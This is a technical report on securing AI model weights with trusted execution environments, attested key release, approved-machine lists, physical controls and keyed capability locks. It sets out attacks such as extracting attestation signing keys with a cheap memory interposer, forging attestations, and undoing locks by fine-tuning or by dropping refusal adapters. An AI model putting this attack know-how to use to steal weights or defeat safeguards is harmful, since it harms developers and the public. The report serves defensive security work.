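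A reproducible build can expose this. It always produces the same output from the same source code, so the bank or the outside evaluator can compile the audited code on its own computer and compare the result with the developer's. If one begins 9f3c and the other 41b0, something has changed the program. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the code to packaging the enclave image, because a different time stamp in one file changes the measurement. If a developer can't make the build reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using software that compares the compiled program with the source.

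Reproducible builds also help when the parties don't trust one another. The developer worries that a program built by the cloud provider might leak the weights, and the provider worries that a program built by the developer might leak its customers' prompts. If both can read the source and reproduce the build, it doesn't matter which of them compiles the program.

The comparison can still miss an attack on shared tools, because two parties using the same compromised compiler may get the same malicious program with the same measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that some build tools for Intel's enclaves were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

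### The cost in speed

In May 2025, Biderman, Narayan and Ré of Stanford published *Mind the Trust Gap*, which describes a prototype that runs a chatbot on a confidential H100. In a test with a Qwen model of 32 billion weights and inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the protection added just under 1 percent to the response time. With 4 to 16 requests at a time, smaller models slowed down more, by about 4.6 percent for one with 8 billion weights and about 28.5 percent for one with 3 billion. Attestation added another two to six seconds at the start of each chat. The prototype ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose virtual-machine code is closed, so its users still had to trust Microsoft.

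In 2026, Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid), Phala (Yin and Wang) and Nvidia (in a July benchmark) published results for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. All three companies sell confidential-computing products, so they have an interest in showing that the overhead is low or that they can reduce it.

| Test | Model | Hardware | Input and output tokens | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
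| Biderman and colleagues | Qwen, 32 billion weights | One H100 | About 8,000 in | Just under 1 percent more latency |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Four B200s | 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 1.5 percent less output per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Eight B200s | 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 2.8 to 3.6 percent less |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Eight B200s | 1,024 in, 256 out | 14.4 percent less |
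| Nvidia | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | B300 server | 1,024 in, 1,024 out | 2.0 to 7.5 percent less |
| Nvidia | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | B300 server | 8,192 in, 1,024 out | 1.0 to 3.6 percent less |
| Yin and Wang | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | One B300 | About 1,000 in, 1,000 out | 26 percent less, with default settings |

Nvidia advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, which matches its best results but not its worst. Nvidia doesn't say how many of the server's accelerators it used. None of the tests involved a model with a trillion weights.

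With eight accelerators, the slowdown from encryption depends heavily on the length of the answer. The accelerators exchange a lot of encrypted data when the model reads a prompt, but much less for each token of the answer. A long answer therefore spreads the delay from reading the prompt over more output, while a service that writes short summaries of long documents would slow down more. Using four accelerators instead of eight halved the slowdown because fewer of them had to exchange data, and the smaller group still produced 94 percent as much text.

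The larger losses come mainly from software. On a single B200 with standard software, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 34 to 39 percent for a model of 8 billion weights. With modified software and a model of 72 billion weights, the loss was typically about 1 percent.

Both companies found that the accelerator calculates at almost full speed in confidential mode and that the delay comes from communication with the main processor, but they disagree about which part of that communication is slow. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to the commands that start each calculation, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer. In their test of vLLM, a common inference program, each step of generating text needed about 185 commands, which added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Recording the commands in advance and sending them as one batch removes most of the delay.

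Yin and Wang also tested vLLM, but they ruled out the commands and attributed the lost time to small copies of data. They measured 1,138 of these copies at about 1.4 milliseconds each instead of 0.03, which accounted for nearly all of the loss. The two teams used different models, accelerators and software versions, so both may be right about their own systems.

Yin and Wang recovered much of the loss by turning off a default vLLM feature that copies the results of one step while preparing the next. The feature speeds up an ordinary accelerator but slows one in confidential mode, where the copies have to wait for one another. In one comparison, turning it off reduced the loss from about 21 percent to 9 percent. Most of their figures come from single runs, so small differences are not reliable evidence.

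For a fleet of 1,000 servers, a 3 percent loss means buying about 31 more to serve the same number of users. A 26 percent loss would mean buying about 350 more. A developer should therefore test its own model and software before estimating what the protection costs.

Running inside a TEE slows training more than inference because the accelerators communicate more during training. Asad and Grunseid found that protected training took about 11 to 13 percent longer on eight B200s, and 24 percent longer with one low-precision format. This slowdown matters for SL4 and SL5, where Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer may want to train the model inside a TEE so that even its own staff never have a readable copy.

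Loading the weights can be the slowest part of a launch. With vLLM's default method, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 63 GB model onto a protected B300. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by copying many pieces in parallel and setting up the secure connections in advance. If loading time grew in proportion to model size, the 1 TB checkpoint would take about 75 minutes with the default method and just over two minutes with theirs. After a power cut, the developer's users would wait that long for the model to come back, even if the key service answered immediately.

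## Sending weights to machines that someone else owns

The bank wants to run the trillion-weight model in its own data centre. The cloud provider owns the servers that run the model for the public, and an outside evaluator may prefer its own hardware to the developer's. In each case the developer can send encrypted shards and release the data keys only to an attested enclave, but the readable weights are then on a machine that somebody else can switch off, open and alter.

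Several companies have published designs for sending weights to machines that someone else owns. Most of the information about these designs comes from the companies, which have products to sell, so it is better evidence of what the designs are meant to do than of how well they work.

### Keeping the weights from the customer

Nvidia has a reference architecture for companies like the bank, which run another company's model on their own servers. According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer encrypts the weights and writes the policy for releasing the keys, and a separate key-release authority applies that policy. The bank's IT staff run the servers. Whoever is responsible for the bank's data decides which prompts the model may receive and what the logs may record.

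The IT staff never receive readable weights, keys or the contents of protected memory, and the developer has no access to the bank's records or logs. The key-release authority controls the keys but, by default, can't administer the servers. The bank and the developer can agree on signed programs, measurements, permitted network connections and logging rules instead of reading all of each other's source code, although Nvidia says that sensitive uses may still need a source review or an outside audit. Nvidia also publishes a version for Kubernetes, software that manages groups of servers, with much the same division of duties.

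This should stop a bank administrator from reading the model's memory, copying readable weights off a disk or attaching an ordinary debugging tool. The administrator can still switch off the servers, which interrupts the service but reveals nothing.

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a proposed standard for the same problem, the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that existing products protect the customer from the model, while the manifest "protects the model from the customer".

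The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and lists the measurements and hardware evidence a machine must present to get the key. It is signed by the developer and by the custodian, which runs the key service. The key service keeps its own record of which manifest applies. Otherwise the bank could write a more lenient manifest, sign it with its own valid keys and submit it with a request.

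After the release, the bank's machine must renew its permission at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving and erase the key. Siddique acknowledges in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that a Python program can't prove it has erased a key from memory just by changing its status. He also points out that attestation doesn't remove any function the approved program has for exporting weights.

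OPAQUE published 91 tests with the standard, and its software passes all of them. The tests check signatures, release decisions, renewals and the records that link a modified model to its original. They use certificates made for testing instead of the chipmakers' real ones, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs in a single ordinary program with a placeholder key. Siddique calls the results a self-test, not an independent certification.

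OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. Those tests are more relevant to the bank, but this is OPAQUE's own account. Help Net Security notes that a developer would have to repeat the test on the machines it plans to use.

### Keeping the prompts from the developer

A customer may want to run the model on its own hardware mainly because it doesn't trust the developer or a cloud provider with its prompts. For example, a bank might want to ask the model about its clients' accounts. If privacy is the bank's only reason, the developer may be able to satisfy the bank without sending it any weights.

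Cohere, a Canadian AI company, began selling an encrypted version of its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026, as Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Cohere operates dedicated machines for each customer. The customer checks the machine's attestation before sending anything. The customer's software then encrypts the prompt with a key generated inside the TEE, so Cohere's staff, the cloud provider and anyone monitoring the network see only ciphertext.

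A Cohere director told Kerner that nobody, including the cloud provider, "can see or access any customer data", but Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that the design doesn't fully eliminate. It also states that some of the low-level firmware is closed source, so customers have to trust the hardware vendors for it.

Cohere's customers never get the machines, so the service doesn't need to protect the weights from a customer who owns the hardware, and Cohere doesn't claim that it does. If the developer of the trillion-weight model offered a similar service, the bank would depend on the TEE to keep its prompts private, but the weights would stay in a building the developer chose.

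### Letting an evaluator look inside

An evaluator may need to study the model's activations and may want to keep its test questions secret from the developer. The vendor Tinfoil offers what *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) calls a "verifiable clean room".

The developer supplies the weights and the software that runs them, and the evaluator supplies the questions and the test program. Both sides agree on the code in advance. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results. Attestation gives the evaluator evidence that it tested the right model, and gives the developer evidence that the agreed program handled its weights.

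Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, used Tinfoil's enclaves to test this kind of evaluation. Its design lets evaluators record activations, change them while the model runs, and trace which parts of the model process each token. The design also restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave, which is essential because an evaluator with enough activations could reconstruct the weights.

On eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, confidential mode added 6.7 percent to the running time of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. It added 33.4 percent when the testers attached a tool for reading activations.

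McCann-Sayles and Verma traced the extra delay to the tool, which can record activations only if the main processor sends each command to the accelerator separately, and confidential mode slows every command. In other timings, apparently for a smaller model, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds and a protected run with the tool took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. Most of that increase came from sending the commands separately, which would slow down an unprotected machine too. A better tool could send commands separately only for the layers under study.

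### Decrypting inside the accelerator

Phones, cars and cameras are harder to protect than the bank's servers because anyone can buy one and take it apart. In many of them, the main processor and the AI accelerator share memory. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) found that a program with administrator rights on one such device, a small Nvidia computer, could recover every weight of three small models without exploiting any bug.

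Naskar proposes a chip design that would keep the weights encrypted in the shared memory. It uses three layers of keys:

1. The manufacturer fuses an RSA private key into each chip, where only a secure component can use it.
2. The developer encrypts the model with a random 32-byte key. It then encrypts that key under the chip's public key, together with a hash that identifies the approved application.
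3. The secure component decrypts the model key, checks the application and loads the key into a decryption engine beside the accelerator. The main processor can't read the key there.

The engine decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time as the accelerator needs them and stores the plaintext only in memory inside the chip, so someone who taps the shared memory gets ciphertext.

Nobody has manufactured this chip. Naskar projects from timings on existing processors that it would read weights at 98.4 percent of the memory's maximum speed, and describes the modelled speeds as idealised upper limits. The design also relies on the manufacturer's firmware to keep the main processor out of the chip's internal memory.

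Each model has only one key, so the developer can send the same ciphertext to a million phones. The developer then only has to encrypt a short message, containing the key and the hash, separately for each phone. But someone who extracts the model key from one phone can decrypt every phone's copy.

| Design | What it hides, and from whom | What has to work | Attacks it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
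| Nvidia reference architecture | Weights, from the company that runs the servers | The processor and accelerator, the inference program and the key-release authority | Side channels (clues such as timing or power use) and physical attacks |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Prompts and answers, from Cohere and the cloud provider | The processor and accelerator, Intel's attestation service and the build process | Side channels, traffic patterns and "deep physical access" |
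| OPAQUE Weight Custody Manifest | Weights, from the customer | The processor and accelerator, the approved program and the custodian | Use of a signing key that someone has extracted from the hardware |
| Tinfoil evaluation enclave | Weights, from the evaluator; tests, from the developer | The processor and accelerator, and the limits on what leaves | None listed |
| Tessera | Weights, from the device's owner | The chip and its firmware | Opening the chip, inducing faults, side channels and tampering at the factory |

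### Three attacks on server memory

All of these designs except Tessera use TEEs in ordinary server processors. In 2025 researchers published three practical attacks on such TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In all three, an attacker with access to the server places a small device between the processor and its memory.

Server processors encrypt a TEE's memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who can watch the memory can therefore tell when a value repeats, even if they can't read it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) names this as a major cause of both the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers used stronger encryption, in which the ciphertext changed with every write, but it protected far less memory.

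The Battering RAM and WireTap attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in October, works on DDR5 and therefore on the latest Intel and AMD servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that the attacker needs physical access and control of the server's operating system. A bank or a cloud provider has both for its own machines.

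The equipment, built from second-hand parts with simple tools, cost less than $1,000. An earlier study had put the cost of a similar set-up at about $170,000, which made it easier to dismiss such attacks as laboratory work.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the keys that sign attestations from Intel machines with every security update installed. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary program look like an approved enclave. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting evidence from a GPU in a different computer, while their own GPU work ran unprotected.

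For the developer, this undermines the most important check in attested key release. Suppose an attacker has extracted a signing key and writes a program that prints any data key it receives. The attacker can sign a report that falsely gives the program's measurement as the approved value, 9f3c, and the signature will be valid. If the attacker also has the bank's credential, the key service will release all 1,024 data keys. Unless the service checks which machine the signature came from, the attacker can do this on any suitable server without entering the bank's data centre.

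Protecting the signing keys would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a secret key directly from an application in an Intel enclave, and another from software in an AMD confidential virtual machine, despite a newer AMD feature meant to prevent such attacks. In Nvidia's current systems, the data keys and weights pass through the main processor's TEE on their way to the accelerator, so a similar attack might expose them. Tessera, and the draft SL5 standard's plan for accelerators that decrypt weights internally, would avoid passing them through that TEE.

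### Why the chipmakers haven't fixed it

Intel and AMD said that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. SC Media reported that neither company planned to release mitigations. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with a software update.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. The chipmakers' position has some merit, because their technical documents had excluded physical attacks for years, which gave a careful buyer some warning. But Schneier's objection also has some merit, because the main reason to buy a TEE is that someone else runs the machine, and that person can usually open it.

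Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever their machine is. The networks' designers had expected a TEE to protect secrets from its owner, but the chipmakers had assumed that the owner would guard the TEE. A developer who sends weights to the bank could make the same mistake as the designers.

Little had improved by September 2026. Sakurai concluded that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic that year. Intel had instead proposed a way to prove who owns a server.

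One of the new attacks that researchers found in 2026 doesn't require physical access to the server. Shen and Qin (2026) showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker who controls the software on a server with AMD's older EPYC Milan processor can forge valid attestations for any firmware version. AMD acknowledged one of the two flaws they used and published a bulletin. New firmware can't restore trust in a processor whose permanent secret has leaked, because the attacker can also sign claims about the new firmware. The developer should therefore not release keys to Milan processors.

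Shen and Qin list two other 2026 attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines, Fabricked and StackWarp. AMD has issued updates for both, and the developer can address them by requiring recent firmware in its release policy.

### Insiders at a cloud provider

The bank has 50 machines and a contract with the developer. A cloud provider may have thousands of machines running the model and a much larger staff. People who follow AI security disagree about whether a developer can prevent a senior executive at the provider from stealing the weights by sending a technician to alter an inference server.

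Those who doubt that weights can be protected on someone else's machines argue that the weights have to be readable while the model runs, and that ordinary data centres aren't designed to keep secrets from the people in charge of them. An executive may be able to authorise access to the machines, while an outsider would have to get past the guards. The doubters can also point out that Anthropic acknowledges its design for accelerators without trusted execution environments (TEEs) would still depend on the cloud provider's security.

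The optimists reply that a missing technical control doesn't prove that the system is inadequate. Cloud providers also have guards, cameras, background checks and access logs, and they separate duties so that no single employee can do everything. Some run data centres for the US government's classified work, so they have experience defending against insiders. On this view, the critics need to explain which of these controls would fail.

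A provider's experience with classified work is a weaker reason to trust it with model weights if the model will run elsewhere. The provider may have excellent controls at a secret government site and much looser ones in the buildings that serve ordinary customers. Even a well-defended site may employ former government hackers, who have practice in getting around such defences.

TEE.fail supports the pessimists on the technical question, because it shows that an insider can defeat today's server TEEs with cheap equipment. The chipmakers don't plan to stop such attacks. But the paper doesn't establish how likely an insider is to succeed unnoticed. The executive still needs a technician, time with the server, control of its operating system and a way to get the weights out. How hard that is depends on the provider's guards and procedures, which outsiders can't easily inspect.

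The disagreement therefore matters most for what a developer promises. The developer can reasonably say that TEEs and a provider's security make insider theft much harder. If it claims that an insider at the provider can't obtain the weights, it needs evidence about the particular buildings and staff, such as an audit in which testers try to reach a running server.

### Lists of approved machines

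The developer can release keys only to processors on a list, which prevents an attacker from using an arbitrary server. Every processor with one of the major TEEs has a permanent identifier. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor design, an organisation reads this identifier at a secure site and signs a certificate for it. When the machine later requests a key, the key service checks the attestation as usual and then looks for a matching certificate.

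Suppose an attacker extracts a signing key from a second-hand server and tries to impersonate the bank. The manufacturer's certificate links that key to the server's processor, whose identifier is not on the bank's list of 50 machines, so the key service refuses the request even though the signature is valid. If the bank sells one of its machines, the organisation that signed the machine's certificate can revoke that certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

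The list also helps against what Sakurai calls a diversion attack, in which someone redirects a connection to a second machine running the same approved program. The measurement is correct on both machines, but only one is in a guarded building.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel's TEEs. Several other schemes do a similar job:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
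|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD only, and apparently not open to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses, and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud | A group of organisations that vote on each addition | Needs costly checks, such as visits by witnesses, and a shared register |
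| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Depends entirely on that organisation's physical security |

This comparison comes from Sakurai, who works for a confidential-computing company and designed TEE Anchor, so it naturally emphasises the weaknesses of the alternatives.

Who signs the list matters more than the choice of scheme. If the bank signs certificates for its own machines, it is only vouching for itself. The developer should sign them after its staff have inspected the machines and the room. Its policy should also accept only accelerators that it has recorded as installed in those machines, because the attack by Chuang and colleagues succeeded with evidence from an accelerator elsewhere.

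A list of approved machines doesn't protect against someone with physical access to one of them. Sakurai assumes that attackers don't have this access and leaves the organisation to protect its own machines. The list can therefore stop a criminal with a second-hand server, but the bank's technicians and the cloud provider's executive can still attack approved machines.

### Guards, cages and sensors

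Stopping those people takes physical security. The developer can require the bank or the provider to keep the servers in a locked cage with cameras and to let nobody in alone. For a valuable model, one of the two people present should work for the developer, because if both work for the provider, an executive there can give orders to both.

An HSM can erase its keys when someone opens the case, which works because nobody needs to repair it while it is running. But technicians regularly open servers to replace memory, fans and accelerators. Each repair would break any seal on the case, and even an intact seal is weak evidence that the case has stayed closed, as the flaw in Entrust's HSM appliances showed.

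A more practical method is for the key service to refuse data keys to any server that has gone offline unexpectedly until two people have inspected it. Someone who opens a server to put a device between the processor and its memory normally has to switch it off, which clears the keys, so the server has to request them again when it restarts. The bank could manage these inspections for 50 machines, even after a power cut. A provider with thousands would find it much harder, and would probably inspect only machines whose case sensors had recorded an opening.

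These precautions depend on honest reporting. If the bank's staff control the cameras, sensors and inspection records, a determined insider can falsify the records and anything the devices report. The sensors should send signed reports directly to the developer, and the developer should treat a sensor that stops reporting as an alarm.

### Purpose-built data centres

Guards and sensors in an ordinary data centre are unlikely to be enough against the most capable states. In August 2026, RAND proposed inference-only sites, which it calls secure inference data centres, to defend against such states. These sites would protect users' data and the developer's algorithms as well as the weights.

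The designers would plan everything together, from the building's purpose to its circuits, and include only the features that inference needs. An ordinary server has many functions that inference doesn't need, and each may contain a flaw. One-way data diodes would connect the separated parts of the site, so a prompt would presumably enter by one route and its answer leave by another.

For the most critical components, RAND recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a design meets its specification. For example, engineers might prove that the protocol between two parts of the site can never carry weights. The proof covers only what the specification describes, and it gets harder to produce as the system grows, which is another reason to keep the software small and fixed.

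The proposal presents SL5 as more achievable than RAND's 2024 report did, partly because it covers much less. It would limit connections, keep the software fixed and restrict who may enter the site, and a public cloud service could hardly accept all these restrictions. RAND recommends detailed design, prototypes and pilot sites as next steps, so the proposal's claim that existing technology is sufficient still needs testing.

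### Choosing for the provider, the bank and the evaluator

No current design can reliably keep weights from someone who controls the building, so the developer can start by asking how much harm a leaked copy of each model would do.

The developer can use the cloud provider for models it already offers to the public. It should keep the data keys in its own key service and release them only to approved programs on listed machines. It should also exclude Milan processors, keep the servers in a locked cage, and require two people for any work on them. These measures should stop criminals and make theft difficult for most insiders, which is roughly what SL3 requires. The developer should keep its newest and most dangerous checkpoint at a site it guards itself, or in something like RAND's data centres once they exist, rather than in the provider's ordinary buildings. When accelerators that decrypt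 weights internally become available, the developer should prefer them for both the public models and the newest checkpoint.

The bank should have to explain why it wants the weights. If it wants to keep its prompts private, the developer can offer a hosted service similar to Cohere's, in which the bank checks the attestation and sends encrypted prompts. The bank would still have to trust the TEE and whoever guards the machines. A successful attack would expose the bank's prompts but would not give its staff a copy of the model.

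If the law or the bank's regulator requires the model to run in the bank's own building, the developer can send last year's model, encrypted separately from every other copy. Nvidia's architecture is the obvious starting point. OPAQUE's manifest could record the release conditions, but the developer should wait to use it until someone independent has tested it on real hardware. The developer's staff should inspect and list the 50 machines and receive the sensor reports. Even with these precautions, the developer should go ahead only if it could tolerate that model leaking, because the bank's staff will have years to attack the machines.

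The weights that an evaluator studies should stay on the developer's servers. A clean room like Tinfoil's would let the evaluator study activations without receiving the model, and the slowdown it causes matters little for a 30-day project.

However, the evaluator must now trust the developer, which controls the machine. The developer could use a physical attack to read the evaluator's secret questions, or forge an attestation and substitute a safer model. The evaluator can guard against this by choosing a server at random from the developer's fleet, recording its processor's identifier and sealing it in a cage that neither side can open alone. If the evaluator still doesn't trust the developer, the two could put the server in a guarded building run by a third party, but the developer would then be sending its weights to someone else's machine again.

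## Using a key to unlock part of what a model can do

Encryption, credentials and enclaves control who can read the weight files, but anyone who can read them can use all of the model's capabilities. A developer may want a narrower scope, in which many people have the same weights but need a key to use a particular capability. For example, the bank could run a model for ordinary office work, while a few biologists used a key to get expert virology help from the same files.

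Researchers have tried damaging a model so that it can only be repaired with a key, withholding part of the model, and training one set of weights to work in two arrangements.

### Damaging a model so that only a key repairs it

In *AdvParams*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) locked image classifiers by changing very few weights. Their program found the weight in a layer that most affected the model's error on 300 sample images, changed it in the direction that increased the error, and repeated this until the model stopped working. The key was a list of the changed weights and the amounts to subtract from them. In a traffic sign classifier, changing 48 of 23.4 million weights cut accuracy from 95 percent to 7 percent.

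This method can be applied to a finished model, but it leaves almost all the weights intact, so further training can repair the damage. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned three locked classifiers on a small set of images, accuracy recovered to between 44 and 62 percent and was still rising when they stopped. An attacker who used the locking method itself to find and undo the changes reached 56 to 64 percent. Xue and colleagues describe the lock as robust against both attacks, which seems generous.

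A customer can also break such a lock by accident when adapting the model to a new task. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* that classifiers locked with AdvParams reached 87 to 92 percent accuracy without the key after fine-tuning on new tasks.

Their alternative, AdaLoc, withholds the 5 percent of neurons with the largest weights in each layer. A neuron here is a group of weights that together produce one activation. The developer replaces the withheld weights with zeros in the copies it distributes, and the key is their true values. Later updates change only the withheld weights, so an authorised user needs a new key but not a new copy of the model. Without the key, the updated classifiers did no better than guessing, with 10 percent accuracy on ten classes and 1 percent on a hundred.

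Wang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who had up to 20 percent of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes, this attacker reached only 28 percent accuracy. A simple classifier trained from scratch on 12,000 of those images would normally do far better, so the low accuracy may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong lock.

AdaLoc's key would also be very large. For the trillion-weight model, 5 percent of the weights take up about 50 GB, and the developer would have to encrypt and guard them like any other weights. Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers and state that their key is not cryptographic.

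### Keeping a module back

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's large weight matrices. For a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, the thin matrices might be 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, which together contain 320,000 weights, compared with 100 million in the original.

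A developer can distribute the main model to everyone and the adapter only to authorised users. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems of this general kind. AdapterSwap has a separate adapter for each domain of knowledge and restricts which ones it can use to answer a request. FlexOlmo builds a model from independently trained modules that an operator can include or leave out.

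Withholding a module is probably the safest of the three methods, because people without the module don't have the weights it adds. The module is also a file, so the developer can encrypt it and issue keys for it, as with a shard of the checkpoint. But once the module is running on the bank's machines, the bank's technicians can attack it like any other weights.

Adapters can also take capabilities away. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) trains adapters that make a model refuse requests for a particular feature, such as mathematics or writing database queries. When a customer connects, the provider's server checks which features they have paid for and attaches the refusal adapters for the others. Ten features need only ten adapters, instead of the more than a thousand separate models it would take to cover every combination.

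Combining several refusal adapters at first made the model answer every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". He and colleagues fixed this by limiting the combined adapter to the strength of the strongest single one. They report that the model refused every request for a locked feature, that at most 5 percent of attacks succeeded, and that performance on the unlocked features fell by no more than 7 percent.

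Those results apply only while the model stays on the provider's server, because someone with the weights could run the model without the refusal adapters. The method could help the developer sell features through its own inference servers, but it would not restrict the bank.

### One set of weights in two arrangements

Some earlier systems use a password in the prompt as the key, training the model to show a skill only when the prompt contains it. El Feghali and colleagues note that an attacker who has the weights can restore the skill by fine-tuning on a small number of examples. Their design, the Tiered Language Model, puts the key in the arrangement of the weights instead.

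Suppose one layer of a model doubles its input and the next adds 3. An input of 5 gives 13. Swapping the two layers changes the result to 16, although every number in the file is the same.

The key to a tiered model is a secret list of swaps involving about 5 percent of the weights. Each swap exchanges two attention heads or two neurons from different layers. Attention heads control how the model combines information from different tokens. Without the key, the model runs in its public arrangement. An authorised user makes the swaps to get the keyed arrangement, which has additional capabilities.

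To build this kind of lock, a developer has to choose which weights to swap and then train the model from scratch to work both with and without the swaps. The developer can't add the lock to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5 percent of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, which wasn't trained this way, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 74.7 to 50.8 percent.

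**The first stage** uses public data. Training computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Let S be the weights that the key moves and R the rest. The gradients are

for S: ∇E(keyed)

for R: ½ ∇E(public) + ½ ∇E(keyed)

where E is the error in each arrangement. The public arrangement uses the weights in S too, in their original positions, but it has no influence on their values. It can reduce its error only by changing R, so it learns to depend less on S.

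**The second stage** adds the private capability. The developer freezes R and trains S on private data in the keyed arrangement, to reduce

E(keyed, private data) + β × D

D measures how far the public model's predictions on public text have moved since the first stage, and β (0.1 in the experiments) sets how heavily to penalise that movement. The penalty is needed because changes to S also affect the public model.

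The developer can repeat the second stage to create ordered tiers, each with its own key and its own 5 percent of the weights. A user in tier 2 applies keys 1 and 2, and a user in tier 3 applies all three. El Feghali and colleagues built a model with German in the first tier, Turkish in the second and Spanish in the third. An extra penalty kept each new language from damaging the earlier ones. The public model's error on English changed by less than 0.005 nats. The gap in error between their 180-million-weight and 650-million-weight models was nearly 70 times as large.

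The key can restrict only what the second stage adds. If the public training data includes instructions for making a toxin, the public model may learn them, so the developer has to filter that data first.

### What the small models did

| Private training data | Weights in the model | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 invented biographies | 180 million | Recalled all 400 exactly | Recalled none |
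| Spanish text | 650 million | Error on Spanish fell steadily | No improvement |
| Examples of following instructions | 650 million | Win rate rose from about 50 percent to over 85 percent | Win rate fell to about 15 percent |

The biographies gave each person's age, profession, hobby and salary. El Feghali and colleagues showed the model three of these facts and asked it for the fourth. The salaries were not round numbers, so the model couldn't get them right by guessing a common figure. Another language model judged the answers in the instruction test.

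These results show that one file can behave as two different models. But the trillion-weight model is about 1,500 times as large as the larger of the two test models, and El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangements may interfere with each other differently at that scale. They also used languages, instructions and invented facts as stand-ins for dangerous skills, because the test models are too small to show whether the method would contain a real one.

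The main experiments trained both arrangements at every step, which roughly doubled the computation. In a separate test, training the keyed arrangement only at every twentieth step added about 5 percent to the computation and worked almost as well. The tiered model also needed about 6 percent more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error on public text. Together, these two increases would raise the cost of training by about 11 percent, or $22 million for a model that would otherwise cost $200 million.

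El Feghali and colleagues measured 41 milliseconds to make the swaps in a model of 30 billion weights on one Nvidia H100. The inference fleet could therefore keep one copy of the weights in memory and switch it between serving public and authorised users, although the current program needs extra memory to do this.

The key is also small. For a model of 100 billion weights, El Feghali and colleagues project a key of 266 KiB, while an adapter with similar abilities would take up 1.9 GiB, about 7,000 times as much. Nobody has trained a tiered model of that size. The smaller figure is also a theoretical minimum, calculated from the number of possible keys. If a model has N parts that can move and the key makes k swaps, the number of keys is

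N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2^k × k!)

With four parts and one swap there are six possible keys, which a file can number with three bits.

A developer could make the key even smaller by generating the list of swaps from a random 32-byte seed and giving users only the seed. It could also use a one-way function to derive each tier's seed from the one above, so a top-tier user would need only one seed. But a small key has limited value for a customer who has already downloaded hundreds of gigabytes of weights, and it is easier to steal than a large adapter.

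### Attacks on the hidden arrangement

El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks, all on the model that had memorised the biographies.

In the first case, the attacker has the published weights and half of the biographies but no key. The attacker fine-tunes the public model on that half and asks it about the other 200 people. The model learned the first half perfectly but answered none of the questions about the rest, even after 100 passes through the data. Two models that had never seen the biographies gave the same result.

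This is good evidence that the facts don't leak easily, but it may not apply to skills. One invented person's salary reveals nothing about another's, so learning half of the biographies doesn't help the model with the rest. But someone who has learned to solve half of a set of chemistry problems can often solve the others. A better test would compare how many examples a tiered model with a hidden skill and a model without it need to learn that skill. If the tiered model needed fewer, fine-tuning would be recovering the hidden training. Either way, anyone with enough suitable data of their own can teach the skill to a published model, whatever lock it has.

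In the second attack, the attacker knows part of the key. El Feghali and colleagues applied random portions of the list of swaps, running 100 trials for each portion size. The model recalled almost nothing until the attacker had more than 90 percent of the list, and then the model's accuracy rose steeply.

The key has too many possible combinations for an attacker to try them all. For the 180-million-weight model, it contains 880 swaps. An attacker who lacked only 88 of them, and knew which 176 parts they involved, would still face roughly 10^159 possible pairings.

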